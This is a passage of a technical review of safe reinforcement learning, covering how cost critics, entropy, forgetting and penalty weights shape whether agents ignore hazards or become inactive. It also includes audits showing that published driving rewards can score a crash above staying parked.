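Estimates of 0.1 and 0.3 have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With $k = 0.5$, the agent assumes a risk of 0.25 and values the short route at 3. With $k = 2$, it assumes a risk of 0.4 and values the route at 0. If the critics' estimates also differ for the long route, at 0 and 0.2, then $k = 2$ gives that route a risk of 0.3 and a value of −1. The correction meant to stop the policy from ignoring hazards then leaves neither route better than declining the job.

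Wu and colleagues recognise that this caution can reduce reward, and combine it with the augmented Lagrangian from the previous section. They reason that a steadier policy collects more experience of the same region, so the critics' estimates move closer together and the safety margin shrinks by itself. In their experiments, the combination oscillated much less than the cautious estimate alone and matched leading on-policy methods with far fewer samples. Cheng and colleagues also use an augmented Lagrangian, but to stabilise a *diffusion policy*, which turns random noise into an action over several steps.

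A simpler method is to train two cost critics and use the higher of their estimates. Gao and colleagues tried this on two navigation tasks, where it reduced the underestimation but did not remove it. They attribute the remaining underestimation to errors that the two networks share. When both critics underestimate a risk, the higher estimate is also too low.

In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) compared three ways of combining several cost critics into a learning target. Using the lowest estimate led to dangerous violations, using the highest made the agent too cautious, and using the average worked best. When they used the highest estimate to update the policy instead, safety generally improved, but on two tasks reward fell without any gain in safety. Their agent also plans with a learned model of its environment, so the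 results may not apply exactly to plain SAC or TD3.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, build caution into the critic's training. Their critic estimates the probability of a catastrophic failure. An extra term in its training objective raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data, so unfamiliar behaviour looks dangerous. Before acting, the agent draws up to 100 candidate actions and rejects those whose estimated risk is above the threshold

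$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\,(\chi - \hat V_C)$$

where $\chi$ is the permitted failure probability and $\hat V_C$ is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round. If no candidate passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimate. In five simulated robot environments, the method cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also derive a bound on the failure probability during training, although the agent must still fail a few times to learn what failure is.

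The threshold can be very strict: with $\gamma = 0.99$, a permitted probability of 0.1 and a recent average of 0.05, it is 0.0005. If few candidates pass, the agent often takes the action with the lowest of 100 noisy estimates, which brings back the selection effect. Caution about unfamiliar actions can also keep the agent following a bad policy. Suppose nearly all the data come from the short route. The critic correctly estimates that route's risk at 0.2 but overestimates the long route's risk at 0.4. With a penalty of 20, the long route appears to return −3, so the agent stays on the short route.

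Old data can make a critic too pessimistic even without a deliberate correction. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) train a safety critic alongside SAC and warn against training it on the agent's entire history. Early in training, an agent that starts along the long route may turn back into the hazard. A critic that learns from those episodes may rate even a careful first move as dangerous. They therefore train the critic on fresh episodes in which it has already filtered out the riskiest actions.

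Exploration can also make a policy too cautious. Li and colleagues tested COX-Q on a simulated overtaking task against a method with the same type of critic but a different exploration rule, which favours actions that might incur little penalty. The two methods had almost the same number of collisions, 99 and 97 in 2,000 test runs, but the other method ran out of time in 887 runs and COX-Q in none. They trained each method only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

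### Forgetting a hazard

An agent can also learn about a hazard, avoid it and then forget it. Suppose a replay buffer holds the last 100,000 trips. If the agent takes the short route on 1% of them, the buffer contains about 200 hits, but at 0.01% it contains only about two. As the critic's network keeps changing to fit the other trips, its estimate for the short route can change too. Once that estimate drifts from 4 to above 5, the agent returns to the hazard.

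In *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning*, Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016) studied this cycle in DQN, a version of Q-learning that estimates values with a neural network. In their toy problem, Adventure Seeker, a player moves left or right on a hill, earns more reward higher up, and falls off if it goes too far. DQN quickly learned a nearly optimal rule for when to turn back. It then alternated between that rule and always moving right, and the rate of falls settled at a constant level despite further training. A variant based on expected SARSA, an on-policy learning rule, did not solve the problem.

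Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network that predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. When a catastrophe occurs, the program labels the last few states before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. It stores the two groups separately and draws half of each training batch from each, so the batches still include dangerous states after the agent learns to avoid them. The method then multiplies the predicted danger of the next state by a *fear factor* and subtracts the result from DQN's learning target.

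In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, plain DQN typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times, while the more successful early trials of intrinsic fear had a few hundred failures. In the less successful trials, the danger network detected danger only five moves ahead, too late for the agent to recover, so Lipton and colleagues widened the radius to 20. They also raised the fear factor gradually over a million steps, because early episodes were so short that every state counted as dangerous.

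The results were less clear in the Atari game Seaquest. Agents with intrinsic fear scored higher but lost lives at a similar rate. They seemed to lose fewer lives early on and later accept more losses in exchange for points. The fear term adds a penalty, so it can change which policy is optimal. Lipton and colleagues argue that the optimal policy stays the same if it never enters a danger zone and the danger network is accurate.

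That accuracy is hard to achieve with balanced batches. If 1% of all states are on the danger list, a state with a true danger of 2% will appear about 67% dangerous in the balanced data. This exaggeration may help when harm is rare, but it could also make an agent avoid a tolerable risk.

Gao and colleagues later applied a related idea to constrained actor-critic methods. Their algorithm, MICE, stores recent unsafe states and adds an *intrinsic cost* to states that resemble them. In eight simulated tasks, it reduced violations while keeping similar returns. Replacing this resemblance-based cost with a constant lowered returns, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

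MICE may protect less well against slow forgetting. Its memory holds unsafe states from the previous policy, so it can have little to store after a long safe period. The published formula also multiplies the weight on intrinsic cost by $\gamma^n$ at update $n$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this factor falls below 1% after about 460 updates. This decay helps prove that the estimates converge, but it weakens the intrinsic cost late in training, when an agent that has long avoided the hazard may need it.

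Li and colleagues also suggest handling sparse costs by replaying informative experiences more often. Lipton and colleagues had tried methods that favour past failures and found no improvement over DQN on their toy problems, though the idea could work better for a separate cost critic.

### Which algorithms are exposed

The table assumes standard versions of the six algorithms. "If used" marks an optional setting, and the cost row applies only to versions with a separate cost critic.

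| Mechanism | A2C | PPO | TRPO | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples of rare harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Derived |
| Limited updates or normalised advantages | If used | Yes | Yes | If used | If used | If used | Derived |
| Reward clipping | If used | If used | If used | If used | If used | If used | Derived |
| Entropy outweighs the safe route's lead | Slight | Slight | No | No | No | Yes | Derived; measured for SAC in a toy problem |
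| Critic overrates return, including a fixed penalty | Less direct | Less direct | Less direct | Yes | Reduced | Reduced | Derived |
| Critic underrates a separate cost | Likely | Yes | Yes | Likely | Likely | Yes | Measured in constrained relatives of PPO, TRPO and SAC |
| Forgetting a hazard | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Measured in DQN and an expected-SARSA variant |

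## What published driving rewards say about crashing

The algorithms in the previous section can fail even when the reward favours the safe course. Arithmetic is enough to check whether published rewards do favour it, and Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) did this for self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and studied ten of them closely. They calculated the return that each reward function gives to a few simple drives, without training any agents, so any fault they found lies in the reward and points to an optimum failure.

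Only one of the ten papers fully specified its reward, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending an episode. Knox and colleagues got the missing details of the other nine from their authors. They could score every reward function except one, which was for a task where collisions appear to be impossible.

### Crashing halfway or staying parked

The first test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Knox and colleagues presume that everyone concerned would prefer to leave the car parked. Seven of the nine reward functions give the crash the higher return.

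| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town, reward for progress | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town, reward for speed | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town, reward for matching a target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Town, planned manoeuvres | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
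| Highway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

(The article prints −515.71 for the crash in the first row, but the formula beside it gives about −2,342, which also fits the rest of the calculation.)

The usual problem is that the car earns reward at every step but is penalized only once for a collision. Under the reward for speed, the car gains points equal to its speed in km/h ten times a second and loses 100 points for hitting another vehicle. At 60 km/h, it regains those 100 points in less than a fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues also subtract 1,000 points for a second in the wrong lane, but the car gains 18,000 by driving half a kilometre.

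The reward for progress comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It adds 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for the damage from a crash that wrecks the car. In the task with planned manoeuvres, a collision subtracts 50, but a parked car loses about 17 every second for missing its target speed.

Knox and colleagues add up rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers discount. Using the papers' own discount factors would not reverse any of the seven results, because the crash comes after the reward for driving.

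Thirteen of the 19 papers also reward habits that usually go with good driving. Knox and colleagues studied eight of these papers closely and found none that guarantees the added rewards leave the best policy unchanged, as potential-based shaping does. One reward penalises every lane change, which discourages the car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

### The crash rate at which driving beats parking

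A reward can pass the first test and still favour reckless driving, because a risky trip does not always end in a crash. The second test finds the probability of success, $p$, at which driving and parking have the same expected return:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{finished}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

This is the break-even calculation again, solved for the risk instead of the penalty.

Suppose that finishing returns 100, crashing halfway returns −50 and staying parked returns 0. Then $100p - 50(1-p) = 0$, so $p$ is one third. Out of three trips, one finishes and two crash halfway. The car covers two route lengths in total and crashes twice, which is one crash per route length. In general,

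$$\text{route lengths per crash} = \frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}$$

On a 1 km route, a car that averages more than 1 km between crashes gets a higher return from driving than from staying parked.

For the two rewards that passed the first test, the break-even distance is 0.11 km per crash at the intersection and 1.02 km in the crowd. Knox and colleagues compare these distances with the crash rate of a legally drunk driver aged 16 or 17. They estimate that rate by multiplying the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group in the United States by 37 to account for alcohol. At the resulting rate, driving scores higher than parking under all nine rewards. Under the strictest reward, driving and parking score equally when the car crashes about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

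The comparison implies that the drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 km between crashes. To require that distance in the invented example, the designer would have to lower the return of a crash from −50 to about −200,000. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 km for US drivers in general. Requiring that distance would take a crash return of about −80 million.

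Knox and colleagues suggest choosing reward values by assigning every outcome a dollar value. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a finished trip is worth $20, driving then breaks even at one fatal crash per 580,000 trips.

The exact distances depend on the assumptions. In the crowd task, the collision penalty grows with the square of the speed, and Knox and colleagues assume that the car crashes at its average speed, about 1.4 metres per second. If it crashed at 10 metres per second and nothing else changed, the break-even distance would rise to about 45 km, still far below 2,000 km.

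The return assigned to parking matters even more. The crowd task gives no reward for arriving, so a finished drive returns −31, and parking returns less only because the calculation penalizes the parked car for 120 seconds of waiting. If a car that never set out returned 0, as Knox and colleagues assume for the highway task, even a perfectly safe drive would return less than parking. The seven failures on the first test would stand under that assumption, because all seven rewards give the crash a positive return.

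Designers can shift this balance without changing the collision penalty. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists penalties for not reaching the goal and small bonuses for every step without a collision. In the invented example, penalizing the parked car by 20 lowers the break-even success rate from one third to one fifth. A bonus for each collision-free step can have the opposite effect, because a parked car can keep receiving it until the episode ends.

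### Why designers keep the penalty small

One argument against the second test is that a large collision penalty can make a policy stop driving early in training and never start again. In the invented example, a car that finishes one trip in ten has an average return of −35, so it would already do better to stay parked. With a crash return of −200,000, it would have to finish about 99.95% of its trips before driving was better than staying parked.

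Knox and colleagues reply that this confuses the definition of the task with a way of teaching it. The largest penalty that still lets a car learn depends on how well it already drives, so the penalty would have to grow as the car improved. They suggest starting from a competent policy, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value during training. They did not test either remedy, and the SafeLife experiments showed that an agent can still stop moving when its penalty starts small.

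*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) also guards against standstill. It keeps the final penalty for a collision small so that a car early in training does not lose reward by starting to drive. Cars can get stuck for other reasons too. Jaeger and colleagues also trained PPO on the reward from an older system called Roach, which adds up terms for speed, position and orientation. When they increased the experience in each update from 256 samples to 1,024, the car learned to stay still on many routes. Its driving score, which combines route completion with a deduction for each infraction, fell from 34 to 2 out of 100.

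A stationary car still collected Roach's rewards for position and orientation. In other runs, the car sometimes waited at green lights because standing at the next red light earned the full reward for speed. Jaeger and colleagues describe both behaviours as local optima, meaning that small changes to the policy do not improve it even though a better policy exists. If so, these inactive policies were learning failures, and a smaller collision penalty alone might not have prevented them.

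### Tuning the reward by trial and error

Eight of the author teams told Knox and colleagues that they had designed their rewards by starting with a weighted sum and changing the weights or terms until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. This process may well favour small collision penalties, because a designer notices immediately when a car stays still but may never calculate how often it could crash and still score well.

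Knox and colleagues also warn that designers may tune the reward to one algorithm and one length of training. They do not object to tuning a separate shaping reward, or to changing the main reward when an agent's behaviour reveals something new about what people want.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied the habit of designing rewards by trial and error in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. In their survey of 24 experts, 92% had designed their latest reward this way. Their experiments used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. Each reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

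They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 of these reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger. A function's rank under one discount factor or learning rate poorly predicted its rank under another. The correlations between rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The choice of algorithm also affected the results. Over 5,000 training episodes with the same reward function, the agent averaged about 46 steps per episode without hunger using DDQN, a refinement of DQN, and almost none using A2C. Across 107 reward functions, the rankings under PPO and A2C agreed most closely, with a correlation of only 0.25.

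Booth and colleagues then gave 30 experts an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Sixteen submitted a reward whose optimal policy fell short of the intended one in at least one layout of the grid. Most of the experts judged how good each state was by itself and ignored how rewards add up. One awarded 0.3 for every step spent hungry but not thirsty, so the optimal policy was to keep drinking forever.

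The same habit could explain some of the driving rewards. A penalty of 100 seems severe compared with the 60 that a car earns in one step, but it is small compared with the 18,000 that the car earns over half a kilometre.

Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 experts overfitted their rewards, meaning they had discarded a reward that worked clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold for "clearly better" was only 4 extra steps without hunger out of 200, so some of the 15 may have lost little. All the experiments used this one small task, which may not be typical.

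A designer can instead check the reward directly against people's judgements. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends the idea behind the first test by measuring how closely a reward's ranking of possible behaviours matches a person's. It warns that the measure can mislead if people's stated preferences differ from what they want.

### Newer rewards and trained cars

The audit of driving rewards does not show how the trained cars behaved. All nine rewards give a finished drive a higher return than a crash, so they favor finishing safely when the car can. With CARLA's original reward, for example, a car that crashes halfway forfeits about 500. The audit covers research papers, not the software in cars on public roads. One of the seven rewards that failed the first test belongs to a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say it should not be judged by real-world safety standards.

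The self-play agents of Cornelisse and colleagues show how far behaviour can differ from the break-even point. They learned with PPO in simulated traffic, where copies of the same policy drove all the cars. Reaching the goal adds 1 to the reward and each collision subtracts 0.75. A car that crashes and stops therefore does worse than a parked one, so the reward passes the first test. By the second test, driving breaks even at 1.25 route lengths per crash. That figure may overstate how strict the reward is, because a collision does not end the episode, and a car that crashes once but reaches its goal still scores 0.25.

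In 10,000 new traffic scenes, an average of 99.8% of the cars in each scene reached their goals and only 0.44% collided. Arriving without a crash earns the highest reward, and the cars had learned to do it. They still crashed about once every 30 minutes of driving, which Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge is far worse than human drivers.

Two rewards from 2026 also allow the reward for earlier progress to outweigh the penalty for a later crash. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026) gives 0.25 for each waypoint and draws the size of the collision penalty at random, to produce a varied population of drivers. At 10 metres per second, the largest penalty is 2, which equals the reward for eight waypoints. A car that passes more than eight waypoints before such a crash therefore scores higher than a parked car, if it incurs no other penalties. Some cars receive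 no penalty for hitting another vehicle, so a policy that ignores hazards may maximise their reward.

*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) sets the return for a 3.2-second stretch of driving to −5 if the car collides, however much progress it made first. A parked car returns about 0, so within one stretch crashing is worse than parking. But if the reward for progress can reach 1 per step, a stretch without a collision can return up to 27.5. Following that stretch with a crash would return about 24 in total, again more than parking.

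The CaRL reward fails the first test by a wide margin. The car earns 1 point for each percent of the route it completes, minus deductions for faults such as speeding. A collision deducts 1 point and ends the episode. Crashing halfway scores 49, compared with 0 for staying parked and 100 for finishing. The main deterrent is losing the points for the rest of the route, so it weakens as the car nears its destination. A collision lowers the total by 51 points at the halfway point but by only 2 when 1% of the route remains.

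This weakness affected training in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, where each episode lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route earlier. Once the car has finished, it has no more progress to lose by crashing. Jaeger and colleagues found that PPO drove aggressively to make quick progress and put less emphasis on avoiding collisions. They added a small reward for every moment without a crash, so that crashing would reduce the total reward even after the car had finished its route.

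## Experiments that vary the size of the penalty

An agent may not learn the behaviour with the highest calculated return, so researchers train the same algorithm several times with different penalty weights to see what it learns. As the penalty increases, the learned policies change gradually from ignoring danger to doing nothing in some experiments, and switch abruptly between the two in others.

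### From ignoring danger to doing nothing

HASARD (2025) is a set of six tasks in the video game Doom, each with three levels of difficulty. The agent sees the game in first person, earns reward for the task and incurs a separate cost for harm. In Remedy Rush, for example, it collects health items and should avoid harmful ones. The tasks are designed so that ordinary algorithms can earn high rewards, and the main difficulty is keeping the cost down.

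To test fixed penalties, the developers trained PPO on the reward minus a weight times the cost. The table gives the results for Remedy Rush, with the reward shown before the penalty is subtracted. The fourth column shows the reward minus the penalty, and the last column shows the highest return that any of the four policies would get under the same weight.

| Penalty weight | Reward | Cost | Return after penalties | Best return among the four policies |
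|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.94 | 50.49 | 89.9 | 89.9 |
| 0.5 | 57.04 | 23.06 | 45.5 | 69.7 |
| 1 | 18.30 | 6.03 | 12.3 | 44.5 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.1 | 10.9 |

At a weight of 0.1, the agent causes about as much harm as PPO does without a penalty, so its policy ignores the hazard. At a weight of 2, its policy is inactive. Between these weights, the agent becomes more selective, and its reward per unit of cost rises from 1.9 to 2.5 and then 3.0. Averaging reckless training runs with inactive ones doesn't fully explain this rise, because a mixture with the agent's average reward of 57 would have a cost of about 30, while the agent's cost is 23.

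The last two columns show that the agent gives up more reward than the penalty justifies. With a weight of 0.5, the reckless policy from the first row would return 69.7, but the agent learned one that returns 45.5. With a weight of 2, the policy from the second row would still return 10.9, so doing nothing is not the best choice. The inactivity therefore looks like a learning failure. Early in training, the agent may pick up many harmful items because it can't yet tell them from the others, and a high penalty would then make collecting anything seem worse than doing nothing.

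The sweep's rewards do not match HASARD's main results, however. PPO without a penalty should earn close to the maximum reward, but in the main results it earned only 50.78 on the easiest level, and the sweep reports almost twice that at a weight of 0.1. The costs are much closer, at 50.49 and 52.44, so the rewards may be on different scales. If the sweep's rewards should be about half as large, inactivity would be the best of its four policies at a weight of 2. But a policy in the main results, with a reward of 28.21 and a cost of 6.75, would return 14.7 at that weight, which is better than inactivity, so the diagnosis of a learning failure holds on either scale.

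### The same penalty in different tasks

HASARD's main results also include PPO with a penalty weight of 1, so each unit of cost subtracts one unit of reward. The penalty's effect varied greatly between tasks and levels. Each cell below gives reward, then cost.

| Task | Level | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 2 | 4.24 / 99.59 | 7.59 / 6.20 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 3 | 49.36 / 23.72 | 49.95 / 19.79 |
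| Remedy Rush | 1 | 50.78 / 52.44 | 28.21 / 6.75 |
| Remedy Rush | 2 | 61.94 / 62.22 | 0.01 / 0.03 |
| Remedy Rush | 3 | 53.16 / 68.27 | 0.01 / 0.02 |

In Armament Burden, the agent carries weapons to a delivery zone and is penalized for overloading itself. Overloading also slows the agent down, so the penalty discourages behavior that already made it worse at the task. The agent trained with the penalty earned more reward and caused far less harm than one trained without it.

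In Remedy Rush, the same penalty led to a reasonable compromise on the first level but made the agent completely inactive on the other two. On the second level, a constrained version of PPO found a safe and active policy, with a reward of 32.92 and a cost of 5.15. That policy would have a return of 27.8 under the fixed penalty, so the inactive agent had again failed to learn a better policy.

Detonator's Dilemma, where the agent's explosions can harm neutral characters, has the opposite problem. On the third level, the penalty reduced the cost by only about a sixth. The same constrained algorithm found a much safer policy, with a reward of 20.49 and a cost of 4.87. But with a weight of 1, that policy returns only 15.6, compared with 30.2 for the harmful one, so this looks like an optimum failure. By the break-even formula, the weight would have to be about 2 for the safer policy to have the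 higher return, and a weight of 2 produced the inactive agent in the Remedy Rush sweep.

### One long fall

The switch was much sharper in Precipice Plunge, where the agent has to climb down into a cave. The agent earns a reward of 0.05 for each unit of depth, and a fall incurs a cost of 0.1 for each unit beyond the first 96. In the sweep, the agent's cost was 399 at a penalty weight of 0.5 and 2.3 at a weight of 1.

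On the easiest level, PPO without a penalty earned a reward of 243.42, which corresponds to a depth of about 4,870 units. A single leap of that length should cost $0.1 \times (4870 - 96) \approx 477$, and the actual cost was 475.62. The close match suggests that the agent jumps straight to the bottom and that reward and cost measure depth in the same units.

With a penalty weight of $w$, a leap of $D$ units returns

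$$0.05D - 0.1w\,(D - 96)$$

At a weight of 0.5, the two terms in $D$ cancel, so the leap has a return of 4.8 whatever its depth. Taking the stairs to the same depth would earn about 243 and incur almost no penalty. This is possible, since PPO with a penalty earned 237.72 at a cost of 0.69 in the main results. If we ignore discounting, the stairs are better than the leap at any positive weight, and an agent that still leaps at 0.5 is missing a policy with about 50 times the return.

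The agent's behaviour changes near a different threshold, a weight of about 0.51, where the return from leaping falls below the zero return from staying at the top. Below that weight, an agent that has never completed the stairs still does slightly better by jumping than by standing still. Above it, the agent has a reason to keep away from the edge and may then have time to discover the stairs. This would explain why the cost drops sharply between weights of 0.5 and 1, although the sweep included no weights in between, so the exact point is unknown.

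Discounting weakens the case that leaping is a learning failure, because the stairs take longer. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the stairs give their reward of 243 evenly over $T$ steps. When $T$ is large, that reward is worth about $24{,}300/T$ at the start. If the leap takes one step, the stairs are better unless they take more than about 5,000 steps. But if the fall lasts 20 steps, with reward arriving on the way down and the penalty on landing, the leap is worth about 24. Leaping would then be the best policy if the stairs took more than about 1,000 steps.

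A learning failure remains the more likely explanation if the stairs take a few hundred steps. The developers could check this by running the agent trained at a weight of 1 and scoring it with the penalty of 0.5 and the training discount factor. At a weight of 1, discounting makes little difference to whether leaping is worthwhile, because the leap returns about −170 even with the 20-step fall.

### Detours around lava

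Nangue Tasse and colleagues ran a similar sweep in a small grid where an agent must reach a goal without entering lava. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step, and entering the lava ends the episode. A random action replaces the agent's chosen action on a quarter of the steps. They varied the reward for entering the lava from −5 to 0 and averaged the results over 70 training runs of 10,000 episodes each.

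Small penalties led to unsafe policies whose episodes ended early in the lava, while large penalties led to safer policies but slowed learning. The automatically estimated penalty described earlier balanced safety and learning speed well. The algorithm was Q-learning with a table of values, so these results don't depend on errors in a neural network or on an actor.

The break-even formula suggests why the agent becomes safer by degrees. If the random action is equally likely to go in any of four directions, each step beside the lava has a 1 in 16 chance of ending in it. Suppose the agent can avoid one such step by making a detour, and expects a return of 0.5 from the rest of the trip. A detour of two extra steps costs 0.2 and pays off once the penalty exceeds

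$$16 \times 0.2 - 0.5 = 2.7$$

A detour of four extra steps is worthwhile only when the penalty exceeds 5.9, which is beyond the range of the sweep. As the penalty rises, the agent therefore has an incentive to add shorter detours before longer ones.

There is little risk that the agent will learn to stand still in this grid, because it loses 0.1 reward for each step it does so. But some failures are unavoidable because the agent starts next to the lava. When Nangue Tasse and colleagues increased the chance of a random action to 0.5, the failure rate rose even though the automatic method set a larger penalty. A designer who judged the penalty by the failure rate alone might keep increasing it after the agent had learned the safest possible route.

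Weights from different experiments are hard to compare because the costs have different scales. When Wolf and colleagues reduced the cost of falling into a hole in their ice grid to 2, they needed a larger weight to get similar results.

### Several rules at once

A designer often wants an agent to follow more than one rule, and each rule needs its own weight. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) tested how much harder the search for weights becomes as rules are added. They trained SAC agents to reach a goal in a simulated arena while following up to three rules: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time.

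The experiment used seven penalty weights for each rule, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. One agent trained for 3 million steps on each combination of rule and weight, then was tested in 1,000 episodes. An agent counted as successful if it followed the rules and performed well on the main task.

| Rules | Agents trained | Successful agents |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
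| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The marker rule was easy to follow because looking at the marker hardly interferes with walking. All seven agents followed it, and many of those with weights between 0.1 and 2 also navigated well. The second rule, about lava, conflicts with the task much more because the lava is often in the way. Only two pairs of weights worked, 0.1 with 2 and 0.25 with 1.

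The discount factor of 0.9 may be part of the reason. It makes a goal 30 steps away worth only 0.04, before counting a small extra reward for getting closer. With a lava weight of 2, stepping into lava 10 steps from now subtracts 0.70, so if setting off carries more than a 6% chance of such a step, the agent does better to stay where it is. With a weight of 0.1, the same step subtracts only 0.035, so the agent can still gain by walking through the lava to the goal. For a goal 12 steps away, which is worth 0.28, an agent with a weight of 2 would accept a 40% chance of touching the lava. The effect of a given weight therefore depends on how far the agent is from its goal.

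Roy and colleagues trained only one agent per combination, so some good weights may have failed by chance, and a finer grid might have found others. But the number of training runs grows quickly with the number of rules. With seven values per rule, five rules would take 16,807 runs.

They suggest using constraints with automatically adjusted multipliers instead. But when they imposed five rules at once, the agent was still inactive, satisfying every rule and failing the task entirely. It succeeded after they added a constraint requiring it to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. Training was faster when this constraint's multiplier also increased the weight of the main reward.

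### Sweeps in SafeLife

Defining what the penalty should discourage is harder in SafeLife, the side-effects benchmark from earlier sections. Its world follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent can move around, create cells and destroy them. It earns points for building patterns or removing red ones, and should leave green patterns intact.

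Partnership on AI's *Introducing SafeLife* describes PPO agents trained with a penalty for every cell that differs from its starting state. On boards that do not change by themselves, the agent removed most of the red cells without damaging the green ones, though much more slowly than an agent without the penalty. The penalty made the agent too cautious to finish the building task. It wandered around looking for a safe place to build and never found one.

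Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports sweeps over the penalty weight on boards that also change by themselves. It rates the trained agents with a combined score:

$$75\,(\text{reward}) + 25\left(1 - \frac{\text{length}}{1000}\right) - 200\,(\text{side effects})$$

In the pattern-building task, every trained agent scored below 0, the score of an agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps. Some agents earned fairly high rewards and others caused few side effects, but none did both.

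Whether an agent scores higher than one that does nothing depends on the factor of 200 in the formula, which is a judgement about how bad side effects are. An agent that earns half the reward in 1,000 steps gets 37.5 points, and a side-effect measure of 0.19 is enough to cancel them. If the measure is 0.3, the agent scores −22.5, but with a factor of 100 it would score 7.5, and a designer would prefer it to the idle agent.

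The discount factor also matters in this task. Weights & Biases chose a fairly low one, 0.97, because inexperienced agents often destroy the patterns they have just built. If an agent gains 1 for building a pattern and loses 1 for destroying it 20 steps later, the discounted total is $1 - 0.97^{20} \approx 0.46$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total would be only 0.18, so the agent would have less reason to start building. However, the lower factor also gives less weight to later damage.

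Removing red patterns was easier, and the agents generally had positive scores. The penalty weight made little difference until it reached about 0.35. Above that, performance dropped quickly, and side effects soon fell almost to zero because the agents had stopped doing the task. No weight in between gave a useful compromise, because performance fell before safety improved, and for a range of weights the agents did worse on both.

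If raising the penalty weight lowers an agent's task reward without reducing its side effects, this suggests a learning failure, because the policy learned at the lower weight would have a higher return even under the new penalty. An optimiser that always found the best policy would never replace it with the worse one. This argument assumes that the side effects measured in testing closely match those penalised during training, which may not be true on boards that change by themselves.

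The third task was to find the exit of a level. The agent could walk through sturdy yellow patterns, which soon grow back, or fragile green ones, which do not. Changing the discount factor had little effect on the score. Larger penalties reduced side effects somewhat, but the agents did not reliably learn to take the yellow route at any weight. Partnership on AI had even worse results with its simpler penalty. A very small weight stopped agents from finding the exit and did not make them appreciably safer. Partnership on AI attributes this to random changes in the penalty, which obscured the rare reward for reaching the exit. Finishing a level also brought the agent to a new one with new penalties.

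The simple penalty counts every change from the starting state, so on boards that change on their own, the agent is also penalized for changes it did not cause. In one example, an agent destroyed the cells that generated yellow patterns so that the board would stop changing. A larger penalty weight would strengthen this incentive to interfere.

A different measure of side effects can give better results in SafeLife. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used a penalty that compared each action with doing nothing, so the agent was less likely to be penalized for changes that would have happened anyway.

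### Whether there is a usable middle

The response to a penalty can be gradual when a task consists of many separate choices. Suppose an agent can collect several items, and item $i$ offers a reward of $r_i$ and an expected cost of $c_i$. The best policy collects an item only if

$$\frac{r_i}{c_i} > w$$

If these ratios vary widely, the agent drops the most harmful items first as the weight rises and keeps the rest, which fits the growing selectivity in Remedy Rush. If the ratios are all the same, the agent drops every item at the same weight. The leap in Precipice Plunge is close to this case, because each unit beyond the first 96 adds 0.05 in reward and 0.1 in cost, a ratio of 0.5.

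An entropy bonus can smooth out an abrupt change in behavior as the penalty varies, as in the earlier SAC example. Averaging across training runs can also make the change look smoother than it is. If agents ignore a hazard in half the runs and are inactive in the other half, the average looks like a compromise that no agent has learned. Publishing the reward and cost of each run would show whether this had happened.

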